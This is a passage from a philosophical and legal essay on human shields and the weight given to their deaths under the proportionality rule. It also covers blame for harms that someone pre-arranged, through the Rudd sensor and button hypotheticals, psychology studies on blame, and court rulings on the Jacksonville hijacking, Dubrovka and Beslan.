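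A third update, apparently the latest, followed in July 2023. The Department of Defense announced in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* that attackers must presume people and objects to be protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) lists a new subsection on checking that a target is military. These changes were not specifically about shields, but they answer one of Haque's complaints, that the 2016 text denied people the benefit of the doubt.

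The Pentagon also revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 but did not publish the new version. The 2013 version allowed attacks on targets with involuntary shields only if the harm to civilians was not excessive. NDTV reported that Bloomberg had reviewed the new version and found new material on reducing civilian harm. The latest edition available to the public is from 2018, so outsiders can't check whether the 2013 sentence about shields is still there.

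### Do shields' deaths count for less?

Suppose that destroying a certain rocket launcher would justify at most four civilian deaths. The law gives no such figure, but a commander who applies the proportionality rule has to set some limit. If shields count in full, he may attack only if he expects to kill no more than four of them. If each counts as half a person, the limit is eight. If each counts as a quarter, it is sixteen, and if shields count for nothing, there is no limit.

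The view that harm to human shields doesn't count against an attack usually rests on the idea that whoever uses the shields bears all the responsibility. Dorf describes Artz's *A Chink in the Armor* (2012) as proposing that attackers should have the right to disregard shields entirely, so that nobody would gain by using them. Haque argues against this view with a hypothetical case in which a commander can strike a target from the north, killing ten passers-by, or from the south, killing twenty people whom the enemy has forced to stand there. If harm to shields doesn't count and the target is minor, the northern attack may be unlawful while the southern one is lawful. The commander could then attack lawfully only by killing the twenty.

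Whoever forced the twenty to stand there is fully to blame for their deaths, but that does not clear the commander, who could have left the target alone. The argument about incentives does not show that the commander is blameless either, because fighters who lose their shields are no worse off than fighters who never had any.

Amnon Rubinstein and Yaniv Roznai proposed a compromise in 2011. According to Dorf's summary, they would not count voluntary shields as civilians in the proportionality judgement. Involuntary shields would still count, but the limit on how many an attacker could kill in an operation would be somewhat higher than for other civilians. An attacker who was unsure whether someone had volunteered would have to presume that the person had not. Rubinstein and Roznai also wanted the law to be clearer that using shields is a grave war crime.

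A law-abiding force unfairly loses an opportunity when its enemy is willing to break the law, and a more generous limit gives some of that opportunity back. Unlike the proposal to ignore shields, the compromise still limits how many of them an attack may kill. Haque agrees about the unfairness but objects that killing shields harms civilians who have already been wronged, rather than the people who used them. In his example of the two routes, giving shields half weight would make the deaths of the twenty forced shields count the same as those of the ten passers-by, so the commander would have no reason to prefer the route that kills ten fewer people.

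Giving less weight to the deaths of human shields also rewards an attacker for believing the worst of his enemy. If he decides that the launcher in the street is there because of the families around it, he is allowed to kill eight people instead of four. He makes that decision himself, often quickly and from poor evidence, and the people he kills can't dispute it. Even an honest officer would be tempted to find that his enemy was using shields.

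Supporters of a discount often cite the British military manual, which allows the enemy's unlawful activity to be taken into account in judging whether civilian losses were proportionate. Haque points out that the sentence does not specify who may take it into account. Its wording closely follows a passage by A.P.V. Rogers, the manual's general editor, about what a tribunal should weigh in the attacker's favour. A court might reasonably be lenient towards a soldier who faced an enemy hiding behind civilians without giving future soldiers permission to kill more civilians.

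The remaining position is that involuntary shields count exactly as much as anyone else. Seth Lazar, a philosopher then at the Australian National University, defended it in *On Human Shields* (Boston Review, 2014). He argued that innocent people's deaths matter in the proportionality judgement because those people have a right to life, which a third party cannot weaken by treating them badly. A woman dragged from her kitchen to a missile site has done nothing to the people on the other side, so it would be strange if her kidnapping made it easier to justify killing her.

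In the same Boston Review essay, Lazar also argues from consistency. Any side that believes it is fighting a just war must think its enemy partly responsible for every civilian death, because without the enemy's wrongdoing there would have been no war. If that responsibility reduced the weight of one death, it would reduce the weight of them all, so shields would still count as much as other civilians. This argument is not decisive, because someone who favours discounting shields' deaths could answer that chaining a person to a target contributes to her death much more directly than starting the war did. The argument from her right to life is stronger, because it does not depend on how directly the enemy contributed.

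An attacker can kill some human shields without blame even if their deaths count in full. Suppose he expects three deaths at the launcher and has no less harmful way to destroy it. If he attacks, the person who put the villagers there is to blame for the deaths, and the attacker is not. If he expects six deaths and attacks anyway, both are to blame.

Voluntary shields are a harder case because they could walk away, which Haque accepts may sometimes seem morally relevant. According to him, the ICRC thinks they lose their protection only if they physically obstruct an attack. On that view, people who stand in a road to keep troops from reaching an enemy post might lose it, but people standing on a bridge would not, because they don't physically stop an aircraft from bombing it. Some experts would also remove protection from people whose presence makes an attack legally harder. Bouchié de Belle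 would apply the ordinary proportionality rule to all voluntary shields.

In practice, attackers can seldom tell whether people are near a target by choice and mean to protect it. Haque cites the scholar Janina Dill, who makes a similar point. Someone who stays in a building after a warning may be a committed supporter of the fighters in the basement, or she may be bedridden, have nowhere to go, or have a man with a rifle at her front door. If attackers must treat doubtful cases as involuntary, any special rule for volunteers will rarely apply.

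### Killing someone without intending to

The proportionality rule governs harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Philosophers defend the distinction between foreseen and intended harm with the *doctrine of double effect*. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. The person must not want the harm for its own sake or use it as a means to the good, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm.

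Two pilots each expect to kill four villagers. The first bombs a rocket launcher, and the villagers die because they are beside it. The second bombs the villagers because he expects their grieving relatives to make the rocket crew surrender. The two attacks kill the same number of people and perhaps gain the same military advantage, but the second pilot's plan depends on the villagers' deaths, while the first pilot's would work better if they escaped. Most people who accept double effect would say the first pilot may be justified and the second is not.

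Shields who stand around a target seem to be in the same position as the first pilot's villagers, unless the attacker kills them to discourage the use of shields, since he would then be using their deaths. The case is less straightforward when a gunman holds a hostage against his body and an officer may have to fire through her shoulder to hit him. The officer would be glad if the bullet missed her, but it is a little artificial to say that he means it to reach the gunman and does not mean it to pass through her. Lazar notes that the philosopher F.M. Kamm has questioned whether killing shields is unintentional, but Lazar grants for the sake of argument that it can be.

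The doctrine of double effect does not settle how much shields' deaths should count. It requires the harm to be proportionate, and people who disagree about the weight of a shield's life will also disagree about which harms are proportionate. A commander who counts each shield's life at half weight and kills eight could claim to satisfy the doctrine as sincerely as one who counts each at full weight and stops at four.

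In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick defined innocent shields as people who pose no threat but will be hurt by the only available means of stopping one, such as innocent people strapped to the front of an aggressor's tank. He asked whether someone may knowingly injure them in order to hit the tank and, if so, whether a shield who cannot fight the aggressor may defend herself against the person shooting at the tank. Two people would then be fighting each other in self-defence, though neither was an aggressor. Nozick did not answer these questions, saying only that a moral theory built on a ban on aggression would eventually have to.

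His second question helps judge how much the shield's life should count. Suppose the woman on the tank has a pistol and can see a gunner taking aim. She does not seem obliged to keep still and let him kill her, even if he is right to fire. The men who tied her there are in a different position, because they could end the danger by stopping their attack. If she may shoot back, she still has her full right to life, and there seems to be no good reason for the gunner to count her as half a person. He may also owe her compensation if she survives his shot, as the shipowner did for the damaged dock.

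### Would New York excuse a man who shot through a shield?

Dorf asked whether domestic criminal law could help settle the dispute about war. He imagined an attacker who is using an innocent person as a shield and is about to shoot a man. The man also has a gun and cannot safely retreat. He can save himself only by firing back, which will probably kill both the attacker and the shield. If both die, Dorf thinks New York law would probably give the man no defence for killing the shield.

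Dorf says the man would be charged with second-degree murder because he was at least extremely reckless about the shield's life. Self-defence excuses him for killing the attacker, but New York's self-defence statute covers deadly force only against the attacker.

Duress is a possible alternative defence, which protects someone coerced into a crime by another person's threat of force that a reasonably firm person could not resist. But the attacker held a shield to stop the man from shooting, so the defence works only if a person can be coerced into doing the opposite of what the coercer wants.

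The remaining defence is necessity, the claim that breaking the law was the lesser evil. New York includes it in a general provision on justification, but Dorf reads that provision as excluding the use of physical force, for which the legislature wrote separate rules. He thinks the same reasoning probably rules out a duress defence too. The result would be the same even if the attacker were threatening a hundred people and one of them fired through the shield to save the rest.

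Dorf says he is not an expert in criminal law, and his reading may be too severe. New York defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and *unjustifiable* risk. A defence lawyer could argue that the risk was justified, so the killing was not reckless and needed no excuse. The argument would be stronger if the man had a fair chance of missing the shield or was saving a hundred people. The American courts that convicted robbers for taking shields do not settle the matter, because those cases were about the robbers' guilt.

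Dorf thinks the strict result is probably right. One of his reasons is that two deaths are worse than one, even if one of the dead is a criminal. That reason is too broad, because it would also require a man to let two murderers kill him when he could save himself only by killing both. Dorf gives more weight to his other reason, that it may be wrong to cause someone severe harm to avoid an equally severe harm. This is more persuasive, because the shield has as much right to live as the man with the gun and has done nothing to endanger him.

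For similar reasons, he doubts that a police officer could usually justify the shot. An officer has no reason to prefer the threatened man's life to the shield's, so the shot would need a good enough chance of hitting only the attacker.

If Dorf is right about New York law, a private person who knowingly shoots through a shield to save himself commits a crime, while a soldier who kills shields in a proportionate attack does not. Dorf argues that this difference counts against loosening the laws of war further. Anyone who agrees with New York's rule should already be uneasy about how much the laws of war allow. Someone who finds it too harsh has a reason to accept that soldiers may cause proportionate harm to shields, as they may now, but still needs a separate argument for letting them cause more, and Dorf had not seen one.

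A state has millions of people to protect and can hardly fight even a just war without killing some civilians, which may explain why the laws of war are more permissive than New York's. But that explanation applies equally to every civilian near a target, including those who merely live there, so it does not justify killing eight shields where an attacker would not be allowed to kill five residents.

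## Does it matter if the harm follows automatically?

In his Boston Review essay on human shields, Seth Lazar answered people who wanted to discount the deaths of shields by treating them like the deaths of hostages. If an army threatens to kill its hostages unless the enemy withdraws, and the enemy stays, the hostages die only if the army then chooses to kill them. If the army instead surrounds a target with civilians, the enemy's attack kills them without any further action by the army. Lazar thought this difference must matter, because only the hostage-taker's part in the deaths is "genuinely intervening".

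A captor who uses an automatic mechanism is a hostage-taker, but his hostages die in the way that shields do. Suppose Rudd has locked two people in a cellar with a bomb. He is walking towards a crowded railway station with a rifle in his bag, and an officer can stop him only by arresting him at once. In the *button version*, Rudd has a transmitter taped to his palm and has promised to press it if anyone arrests him. In the *sensor version*, a device in his jacket detonates the bomb as soon as anyone restrains him. In both versions, the officer knows about the arrangement and nobody can reach the cellar in time. She arrests him, and the hostages die.

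In the sensor version, as with shields, the harm follows the stopper's action without anyone making another choice. But this may not change who is to blame.

### What the officer loses when nobody can relent

In the button version, the hostages are still alive when the officer takes hold of Rudd, and he may not press the button, either because he was bluffing or because he loses his nerve. His threat has already failed, so killing the hostages would gain him nothing and would probably add decades to his sentence. The officer can also try to talk to him or tear the transmitter off his hand. None of this helps in the sensor version, because the officer's own act completes the harm, and she is the last person who could have kept the hostages alive.

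Part of this argument is about probability. If the officer thinks there is an even chance that Rudd will press the button, she should expect one death on average rather than two, which makes the arrest easier to justify. But an automatic harm isn't always more likely than one a person must carry out. A home-made sensor might fail half the time, and Rudd might have made the same threat twice before and carried it out both times. If the officer is equally certain of two deaths in both versions, probability gives her no reason to treat them differently.

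In the button version, the officer goes ahead with an arrest knowing that Rudd will respond by killing two people, whereas in the sensor version she sets off the bomb herself. Most people think killing someone requires a better reason than letting somebody else kill them, even if the number of deaths is the same. Anyone who shares Bernard Williams's objection to negative responsibility should therefore think the officer needs a somewhat stronger justification in the sensor version, though protecting the people at the station may well provide it.

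### The choice Rudd made beforehand

The opposing argument is that Rudd makes the same decision in both versions, only earlier in one. When he fitted the sensor, he decided that these two people would die if anyone arrested him. He also gave up the chance to change his mind after the arrest, which hardly makes him less to blame for showing no mercy. Someone who posts poisoned chocolates does nothing more on the day the victim opens them, but nobody thinks him less of a murderer than someone who pours the poison in person.

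Rudd could also have taken the jacket off at any time until the officer touched him, so it is a little misleading to say that he made one choice and then lost control. A captor with a button has a few seconds to relent after the arrest, whereas Rudd had all the hours between fitting the sensor and meeting the officer.

Rudd's character looks somewhat different in the two versions. If he presses the button, he kills two people when their deaths can no longer help him, which looks like spite. If he uses the sensor, he may sincerely hope that the bomb never goes off, but the button at least leaves him room for pity. It is hard to rank these considerations, and both seem minor compared with his willingness for two prisoners to die.

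The two arguments are about different people, so both can be right. Rudd is about equally to blame whether he uses a button or a sensor. The officer does something different in the two versions, and we can reasonably ask more of her when she sets off the explosion herself. The two judgments would conflict only if Rudd and the officer had to divide a fixed amount of blame.

### Machines that punish

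Philosophers have discussed automatic devices mainly to justify punishment. Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, argued that punishment is fundamentally a practice of self-protective threats. He thought that if threatening a would-be thief with prison doesn't violate his rights, then imprisoning him doesn't either. The step from threat to punishment is hard to justify because the threat has already failed by the time anyone punishes the thief.

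The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, explains how Quinn used an imaginary machine to argue from a right to threaten to a right to carry out the threat. If people may threaten an aggressor in self-defense, they may also program a device to carry out the threat. And if they may have the device do it, they may do it themselves. The argument depends on there being no moral difference between setting up a harm in advance and inflicting it later.

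Alexander (1980), in *The Doomsday Machine*, describes a satellite that detects every crime and disintegrates any offender who has no excuse, even for deliberately parking too long. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime. Alexander compares it to a moat around a castle. If a burglar writes to say that he can't swim and is coming anyway, the owner surely need not drain the moat. Alexander concludes that a harm out of all proportion to the offence can be permissible if the person who suffers it had no right to do what he did and had fair warning.

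Alexander then raised a doubt about his own example. A castle owner comes home to find crocodiles in his moat attacking a trespasser who had been warned. The owner has a whistle that will call them off. Alexander asked whether the owner must blow it, and remarked that if so, people may have "a great incentive for building a Doomsday Machine". An owner who expected to have a duty of mercy could avoid it by throwing the whistle away.

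Most people would say that the owner must blow the whistle. If they are right, it is hard to believe that he could improve his moral position by getting rid of the whistle beforehand so that he wouldn't have to save anybody. Rudd's case is clearer. He has a duty not to press the button, and he can't escape that duty by replacing the button with a sensor.

Finkelstein objected to the inference from automatic devices to punishment by hand. Someone who sets up an automatic device decides on the threat and the harm together, in a "single, up-front choice", so whatever justifies installing the device, such as the crimes it will prevent, also justifies the harm. Someone who punishes by hand has to choose again after the threat has failed, when it is too late to prevent what the offender has done. She thought Quinn and Alexander had assumed away the hardest part of the problem, and she left such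 devices out of her own account.

This is a good objection to using the machine to defend punishment, but it supports blaming Rudd for what his sensor does. If the harm is part of the up-front choice when that choice is good, it must also be part of it when the choice is wicked, so Rudd's decision to fit the sensor included the hostages' deaths. A button would require him to make a second choice, to press it, which the sensor makes unnecessary. This difference would matter if he were trying to show that he had acted permissibly, since each choice would need its own defence, but he has no defence for any of them.

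An arranger could not use Alexander's justification for the satellite either. His conditions cover people who defend their rights against someone who has no right to violate them, but the officer has a right to arrest a man who is about to shoot people at a station. Rudd did warn her, and arrangers tend to emphasize their warnings, but the bomb kills the people in the cellar, who can't act on a warning. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, thinks it is "not at all obvious" how warning someone that we will harm her helps to justify harming her if she ignores the warning. It is even less obvious how warning her could justify harming somebody else.

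Alexander's conditions may permit too much even when the defender is honest. He accepted that a sheriff could clear sunbathers off a courthouse lawn by announcing that a machine gun on the roof would start firing in five minutes. Finkelstein called this kind of theory the Extreme Account. Because it would let a sheriff shoot people for trespassing, it is not a promising source of limits on what arrangers may do.

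### Can a choice made in advance count as an intervening action?

Under Alan Gewirth's principle of the intervening action, a person who refuses to give in to a threat is not responsible for the harm if someone else then knowingly causes it. The principle covers the button version if an arrest counts as a refusal, but not the sensor version, because nobody acts after the officer. Her action is the only one between Rudd's preparations and the deaths. She knows the circumstances, and if a critic could show that she was reckless, the principle would shift all the responsibility from Rudd to her.

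A defender of the principle could reword it so that timing doesn't matter. The new version might be that A is not responsible for a harm that follows from A's act if another person, B, knowingly arranged for it to follow and intended it, whether B chose this before or after A acted. It would also have to cover conditional intentions, because Rudd wants the hostages to die only if someone arrests him.

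The rewording takes away Gewirth's reason for the principle. He thought B was responsible because B's action was the more direct cause of the harm and was sufficient for it. In the sensor version, Rudd's action is the less direct cause, and it isn't sufficient, since the sensor would have done nothing if everyone had left him alone. The defender needs another reason, perhaps that Rudd designed the sequence and chose its victims. That is a good reason to blame Rudd, but it doesn't explain why the officer should be free of blame.

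The new wording also clears people who are plainly guilty. Suppose a barman knows that a guest has poisoned a bottle of whisky to kill a rival. The rival orders a glass, and the barman pours it from that bottle because he can't be bothered to fetch another from the storeroom. The poisoner made his choice in advance, knew what he was doing and intended the death. Under the reworded principle, the barman is therefore not responsible. Gewirth's original wording does not clear him, because no one who knew about the poison acted after he did.

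An air force could also use the reworded principle to justify bombing any number of human shields. It could say that whoever put them there had made the relevant choice in advance, at least if he was willing for them to die. The Pentagon took a position close to this in 2015 and gave it up the following year.

One could exclude these cases by adding that A must have had a good enough reason to go ahead. The barman had none, and the officer did if she saved many people at the station. This gives the right answers, but only because of the added condition. In both versions, whether the officer is to blame depends only on whether she had a good enough reason. The same is true of the radio manager, who was to blame in both because she lacked a good enough reason for refusing to play a song. It seems better to give up the principle than to keep rewording it. Leaving it as Gewirth wrote it would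 be worse, because a captor could then transfer responsibility to the police by using a sensor.

### How people judge a chain of events

Psychologists have tested how people assign cause and blame when one person's act leads to harm through another's. Their results show how people judge, but not whether those judgements are correct, since most people might be wrong about the officer. The results are still useful because jurors are ordinary people and philosophers often appeal to what "most people" would say.

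The most useful experiments for this purpose are the seven in Murray and Lombrozo (2017), *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*. Each had 480 participants in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read one of six stories in one of four versions, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each character had caused the death, deserved blame, was morally responsible and had acted of his own free will. The researchers averaged the four answers into a single score.

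In one story, Cedric is having breakfast outside a Manhattan bistro. A tourist on top of a skyscraper drops something that lands in a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and Cedric falls backwards, hits his head and dies. The researchers varied what the tourist and the businessman intended and foresaw.

The sixth experiment includes the closest match to an arranger and a stopper. The tourist drops a nut, meaning to kill Cedric by making the businessman jump. The businessman foresees that Cedric will die but jumps only to avoid being scalded by hot coffee. Across the six stories, the person in the tourist's position scored 6.30 and the person in the businessman's position scored 3.74, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Participants gave the second person 4.18 for causing the death but only 3.37 for deserving blame, so they seem to have distinguished causation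 from blame much as the law does. Avoiding a scalding is a far weaker reason than saving people at a station, so participants might judge the officer less harshly.

#### Intention

Intention had the largest and most consistent effect. In the fifth experiment, the second person scored 5.65 if he intended the death and 3.81 if he only foresaw it. The first person's intentions sometimes affected the second person's score too. In the sixth experiment, when the second person intended the death, he scored 4.87 if the first person also intended it and 5.44 if the first person only foresaw it. But when the second person only foresaw the death, the first person's intention to kill made no significant difference. The second person's score was low in that case because he had not intended the death himself, not because the first person had.

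The seventh experiment compared ordinary pressure with what the researchers called *bypassing*, in which the first person interferes directly with the second person's mind. If the tourist drugs the coffee to make the businessman want to kill, the businessman's decision is no longer really his own. Bypassing reduced the second person's score from 5.42 to 3.63 when he intended the death. Most stoppers would not benefit from that reduction, because arrangers like Rudd change only the officer's options and don't interfere with her mind.

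Having few options can also reduce blame. Murray and Lombrozo cite a 2006 study by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley in which hijackers make one hostage kill another. The more effectively the hijackers had restricted the killer's alternatives, the less responsible participants held him.

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), asked whether people blame someone less for acting under a constraint if a third party created the constraint to make him act that way. In one case, a government's influence leads workers to attack a village. Participants blamed the workers less if the government intended the attack than if it didn't. But the reduction appeared only when the workers did exactly what the government intended. Rudd wants the officer to leave him alone, and she does the opposite, so this effect would probably not reduce the blame people give her.

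#### Foresight and care

The evidence on foresight is mixed. In Murray and Lombrozo's fourth experiment, where neither person intended the death, the first person's score was higher when he foresaw the consequences of his own act. The second person's foresight of the consequences of his act made no significant difference to his score, which stayed close to 4. Other researchers have found a more general effect. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the main events in sequences that ended badly. Later researchers cite that article and a 1981 study by Fincham and Shultz as evidence that people hold someone less responsible for an outcome he did not foresee.

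What a person does with the knowledge seems to matter too. Elizabeth Gilbert describes an experiment in which Sarah has an accident because of faulty brakes. Participants thought Josh had done more to cause the accident if he knew about the brakes, but if he had also warned Sarah, they rated him almost as low as if he had known nothing. An officer who knows about the bomb and tries to get the hostages out before making the arrest might likewise be seen as less of a cause of the harm.

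Nobes et al. (2023) asked people to judge a man who kills someone he believes is an intruder, using a bat or a gun. The victim turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. In the first experiment, the victim's identity only slightly affected the 300 participants' judgements, but their ratings of blame, wrongness and punishment depended substantially on how negligent they thought the killer had been. This suggests that people may be fairly lenient towards someone who takes care when stopping an agent, even if an innocent person dies.

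Mandel (2010), however, found in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* that ratings of causal impact, but not of control or foreseeability, predicted how much people blamed those involved in a negligent accident. If people judged the officer in the same way, they might blame her more in the sensor version simply because her act seems to have more causal impact.

#### Position in the chain

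Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, tested whether it matters who acts last. They showed 90 people in Britain a story loosely based on a real murder case. Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica, Ben does so, and she dies. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave Ben 89.9 for causal responsibility and Adam 75.0. The blame scores were closer, at 91.0 for Ben and 83.4 for Adam.

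Those two blame scores add up to 174. Participants could give each man any score, and they did not treat blame as something the two had to divide. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* similarly reports that people assign more total blame when there are more actors.

In their second study, with 99 participants, Cheung and her colleagues lengthened the causal chain for some of them. In the longer version, Veronica survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg, which later causes her to fall downstairs and die. These participants held both men less causally responsible and thought they deserved less punishment, but did not blame them significantly less. The average scores were still above 75. The difference between Adam and Ben was no longer significant, which suggests that Ben had scored higher in the first study partly because he was nearest to the death. In a third study, Adam's ratings fell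 only if he had not intended the death, whatever Ben intended.

Acting last matters less if the last person has done nothing wrong. In other experiments, people who read about two agents doing the same thing in turn tended to pick the later one as the cause, but this preference almost disappeared when only the earlier one had broken a rule. That result probably fits the officer better than the murder case does, because Ben is a hired attacker working with Adam, while the officer is trying to stop Rudd.

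These participants were mostly people in the United States and Britain who answered questions online, and others might judge differently. A review by Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, found that the weight people give to intentions varies between cultures and legal systems, and with whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment.

None of the stories described here is about somebody who stops a wrongdoer and sets off a harm the wrongdoer had prepared, and none compares a person who carries out a threat himself with one who leaves it to a device. A researcher could test both by giving one group the button version and another the sensor version. Murray and Lombrozo's first experiment gives some idea of what to expect for Rudd. The murderous tourist's score was 6.33 when his plan worked through a man he had drugged, and 6.59 when it worked through a drugged dog that jumped up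 automatically. The officer's score is harder to predict, because people might see her as more of a cause in the sensor version without thinking she deserved more blame.

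## What must the stopper know and do before acting?

A stopper shares the blame for a pre-arranged harm if they knew, or should have known, that stopping the agent might set it off, and went ahead even though they had a safer way or the harm was excessive. The first condition is needed because people can't look for a way around a danger they have no reason to suspect. But knowledge alone isn't enough for blame. The officer who arrests Rudd knows about the bomb in the cellar and can't get to it in time, yet she may be right to make the arrest. Most stoppers know less than she does and have more options.

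A stopper can also be at fault for having carelessly let the agent set up the harm, even if they later handle the stop perfectly.

Courts have judged police and security forces on all these points. The cases were about compensation or a state's duties under human rights law, not moral blame, but the courts still had to decide what a careful stopper would have done.

### Nineteen minutes in Jacksonville

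In the early hours of 4 October 1971, George Giffe forced his estranged wife and two pilots on to a small chartered plane in Nashville at gunpoint. An armed acquaintance, Bobby Wallace, went with them. According to *Downs v. United States* (M.D. Tenn. 1974), Giffe said he had 12½ pounds of plastic explosive, with a timer he had to reset about every ten minutes to stop it going off. If that was true, nobody on board could safely overpower him. He wanted to fly to the Bahamas, and the plane landed at Jacksonville, Florida, to refuel.

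James O'Connor, the FBI agent in charge, refused to provide fuel and told his men that this would be a "waiting game". The pilot, Brent Downs, warned over the radio about the explosives and said the agents were endangering lives, but he didn't mention the timer. Giffe let the co-pilot get off to bargain for fuel and then let Wallace off too, and O'Connor detained them both. About 15 minutes after the plane had parked, O'Connor ordered his agents to block its way out and shoot one of its tyres. Giffe then killed his wife and Downs and fatally shot himself, 19 minutes after the FBI had taken charge.

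Downs's widow, the guardians of Mrs Giffe's daughter and the plane's owner sued the United States. The trial judge thought courts could hear such a claim because they already reviewed cases in which officers carelessly shot bystanders. He saw no reason to treat an officer differently for "inducing another to pull the trigger". But he found that O'Connor had not been negligent, because reasonable people could disagree about what he should have done.

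A federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, overturned that finding in *Downs v. United States* (1975). The judges faulted O'Connor not for refusing the fuel but for turning a waiting game that was working into a "shooting match". Two people had already left the plane safely. The judges thought a reasonable agent would have waited longer and tried to reason with Giffe. O'Connor had also departed from the FBI's confidential guidelines, which put far more weight on the hostages' safety. His reasons contradicted each other, because he thought Giffe was rational enough to respond sensibly when agents disabled the plane but too irrational to put up with more delay.

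O'Connor's main fear was that the plane would take off with less than thirty minutes' fuel, and he thought the hostages had a better chance on the ground. This was a serious reason, but the appeal court answered that the plane had not moved and, with more delay, might have run out of fuel where it stood. The court's argument seems stronger, because O'Connor could have waited and still used force later, but he couldn't undo the first shot. He might also have blocked the taxiway without shooting.

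Giffe's decision to kill did not protect the FBI from the claim, although under Gewirth's principle of the intervening action it would have removed the agents' responsibility altogether. The Sixth Circuit treated that decision as what O'Connor should have tried to avoid provoking. The government had to pay, just as the English police had to pay Gail Kinchen's mother.

O'Connor could have known more than he did. The co-pilot said that when O'Connor heard about the explosives, he called the story a "bunch of malarky", and the trial judge found that he hadn't tried to learn about Giffe's state of mind. Mrs Giffe's parents had told an FBI agent in Nashville that Giffe was neurotic and often carried a pistol, and that the bureau should be careful with him. The agent passed this on to the Memphis office, but it never reached O'Connor.

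O'Connor never received the warning, so it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring it. But the FBI did receive it, and an organisation ought to answer for what its people knew and failed to pass on. O'Connor should answer only for what he knew and what he could have learned, for instance by questioning the co-pilot standing in front of him.

The appeal judges accepted that officers make hard decisions in seconds, but expected more of people trained for emergencies. Such a person must use "the highest degree of care commensurate with all facts within his knowledge" when innocent people may die. The court awarded $269,441 to Downs's widow for herself and her children, $56,958 to the guardians of Mrs Giffe's daughter and $62,131.98 to the plane's owner.

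### A theatre and a school

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on two much larger rescues, both in Russia. The court decides whether a state, rather than an individual, has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 2 protects the right to life.

On 23 October 2002, more than 40 Chechen separatists took more than 900 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. They rigged the building with explosives, placed 18 suicide bombers among the hostages and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on 26 October, security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system, and a special squad went in when the bombers lost consciousness. The bombers never set off their explosives, and more than 730 hostages got out alive. But investigators had counted 129 dead hostages by the end of the year, and the court later concluded that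 the gas was a primary cause of many of the deaths.

In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to storm the theatre because the terrorists were well armed and committed, an explosion would probably have killed everyone in the hall, and days of negotiation had achieved little. The applicants, former hostages and relatives of the dead, argued that nobody would have died if the authorities had kept negotiating. The court replied that most of the demands were unrealistic, and declined to set a general rule about negotiating with terrorists.

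The court also considered why some terrorists who stayed awake for a while after the gas spread did not detonate the bombs. They might have been merciful, but they might equally have been confused or waiting for orders, and the authorities couldn't have known beforehand. The court applied the rule that an honest belief, held for good reasons at the time, can justify force even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

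The judges were stricter about the parts of the operation that the authorities had time to plan and could control. They accepted the use of gas, but held that Russia had violated the right to life by preparing the rescue badly. The evacuation started late, the services involved did not share enough information, and there was too little medical help at the theatre. Russia had also failed to investigate its own conduct properly.

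The gas was a way of disarming the terrorists first, since it was meant to knock out the people holding the detonators. But the gas was itself dangerous, and the authorities had apparently not prepared hospitals for its effects. They had sent a senior doctor to check that hospitals were ready for missile and explosion wounds, the harm the terrorists had arranged, but the applicants said nobody had told hospital staff about the properties of the gas.

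Two years later, on 1 September 2004, terrorists seized more than 1,100 people at a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and rigged the gymnasium with explosives. On the third day, explosions went off in the gymnasium and Russian forces stormed the building. Some 334 civilians died, including 186 children. The forces had used grenades, tanks and flamethrowers, according to WGBH's *Serious Failings by Russia in Deadly Beslan School Siege, European Court Says* (2017).

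The European Court of Human Rights' *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) again accepted the decision to use force. After the first explosions, with terrorists firing at hostages who were trying to escape, the authorities had no other choice. But the court found serious failures before and during the assault:

- The authorities had known for several days that terrorists planned to attack a school in the area on 1 September, yet the attackers reached it without meeting any security measures.
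- Nobody officially settled who was in charge until about thirty hours into the siege, and the services concerned had no rescue plan for two and a half days.
- The security forces used powerful, indiscriminate weapons while terrorists and hostages were mixed together, and Russian law set no proper limits on such force.

All seven judges agreed that there had been a failure to prevent the attack and that the investigation had been inadequate, but two dissented on the planning and on the weapons.

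The excessive force at Beslan is easier than usual to recognize because the state was endangering the same people it was trying to save. The comparison is harder when one group benefits and another suffers, as with the crowd at the station and Rudd's two prisoners. But Rudd's guilt doesn't make his prisoners' deaths count for less, just as it wouldn't if they were human shields.

Investigators never established for certain how a third of the Beslan victims died. The court therefore could not say which hostages the state's weapons had killed, but it held that the weapons had contributed to the casualties, partly because Russia had not properly investigated the deaths. This seems fair, because if uncertainty always helped the stopper, careless stoppers would have a reason not to keep records.

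The finding about prevention concerns the earlier kind of fault, carelessness that lets an agent arrange a harm. It would have stood even if the soldiers had behaved perfectly on the third day. To establish this fault, the court asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known at the time, of a real and immediate risk to life, and whether they had some control over the situation. The authorities at Beslan had advance word of a date and a type of target, while the court accepted that the Moscow hostage-taking had come as a surprise.

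### When the usual remedy is the trigger

Programmers build a lot of software from packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public collections such as npm. To publish a package, a programmer's computer uses a token, which works rather like a password. If someone steals the token, the owner's natural response is to cancel it. Several recent worms, malicious programs that spread by copying themselves, were set up so that cancelling the token would trigger harm.

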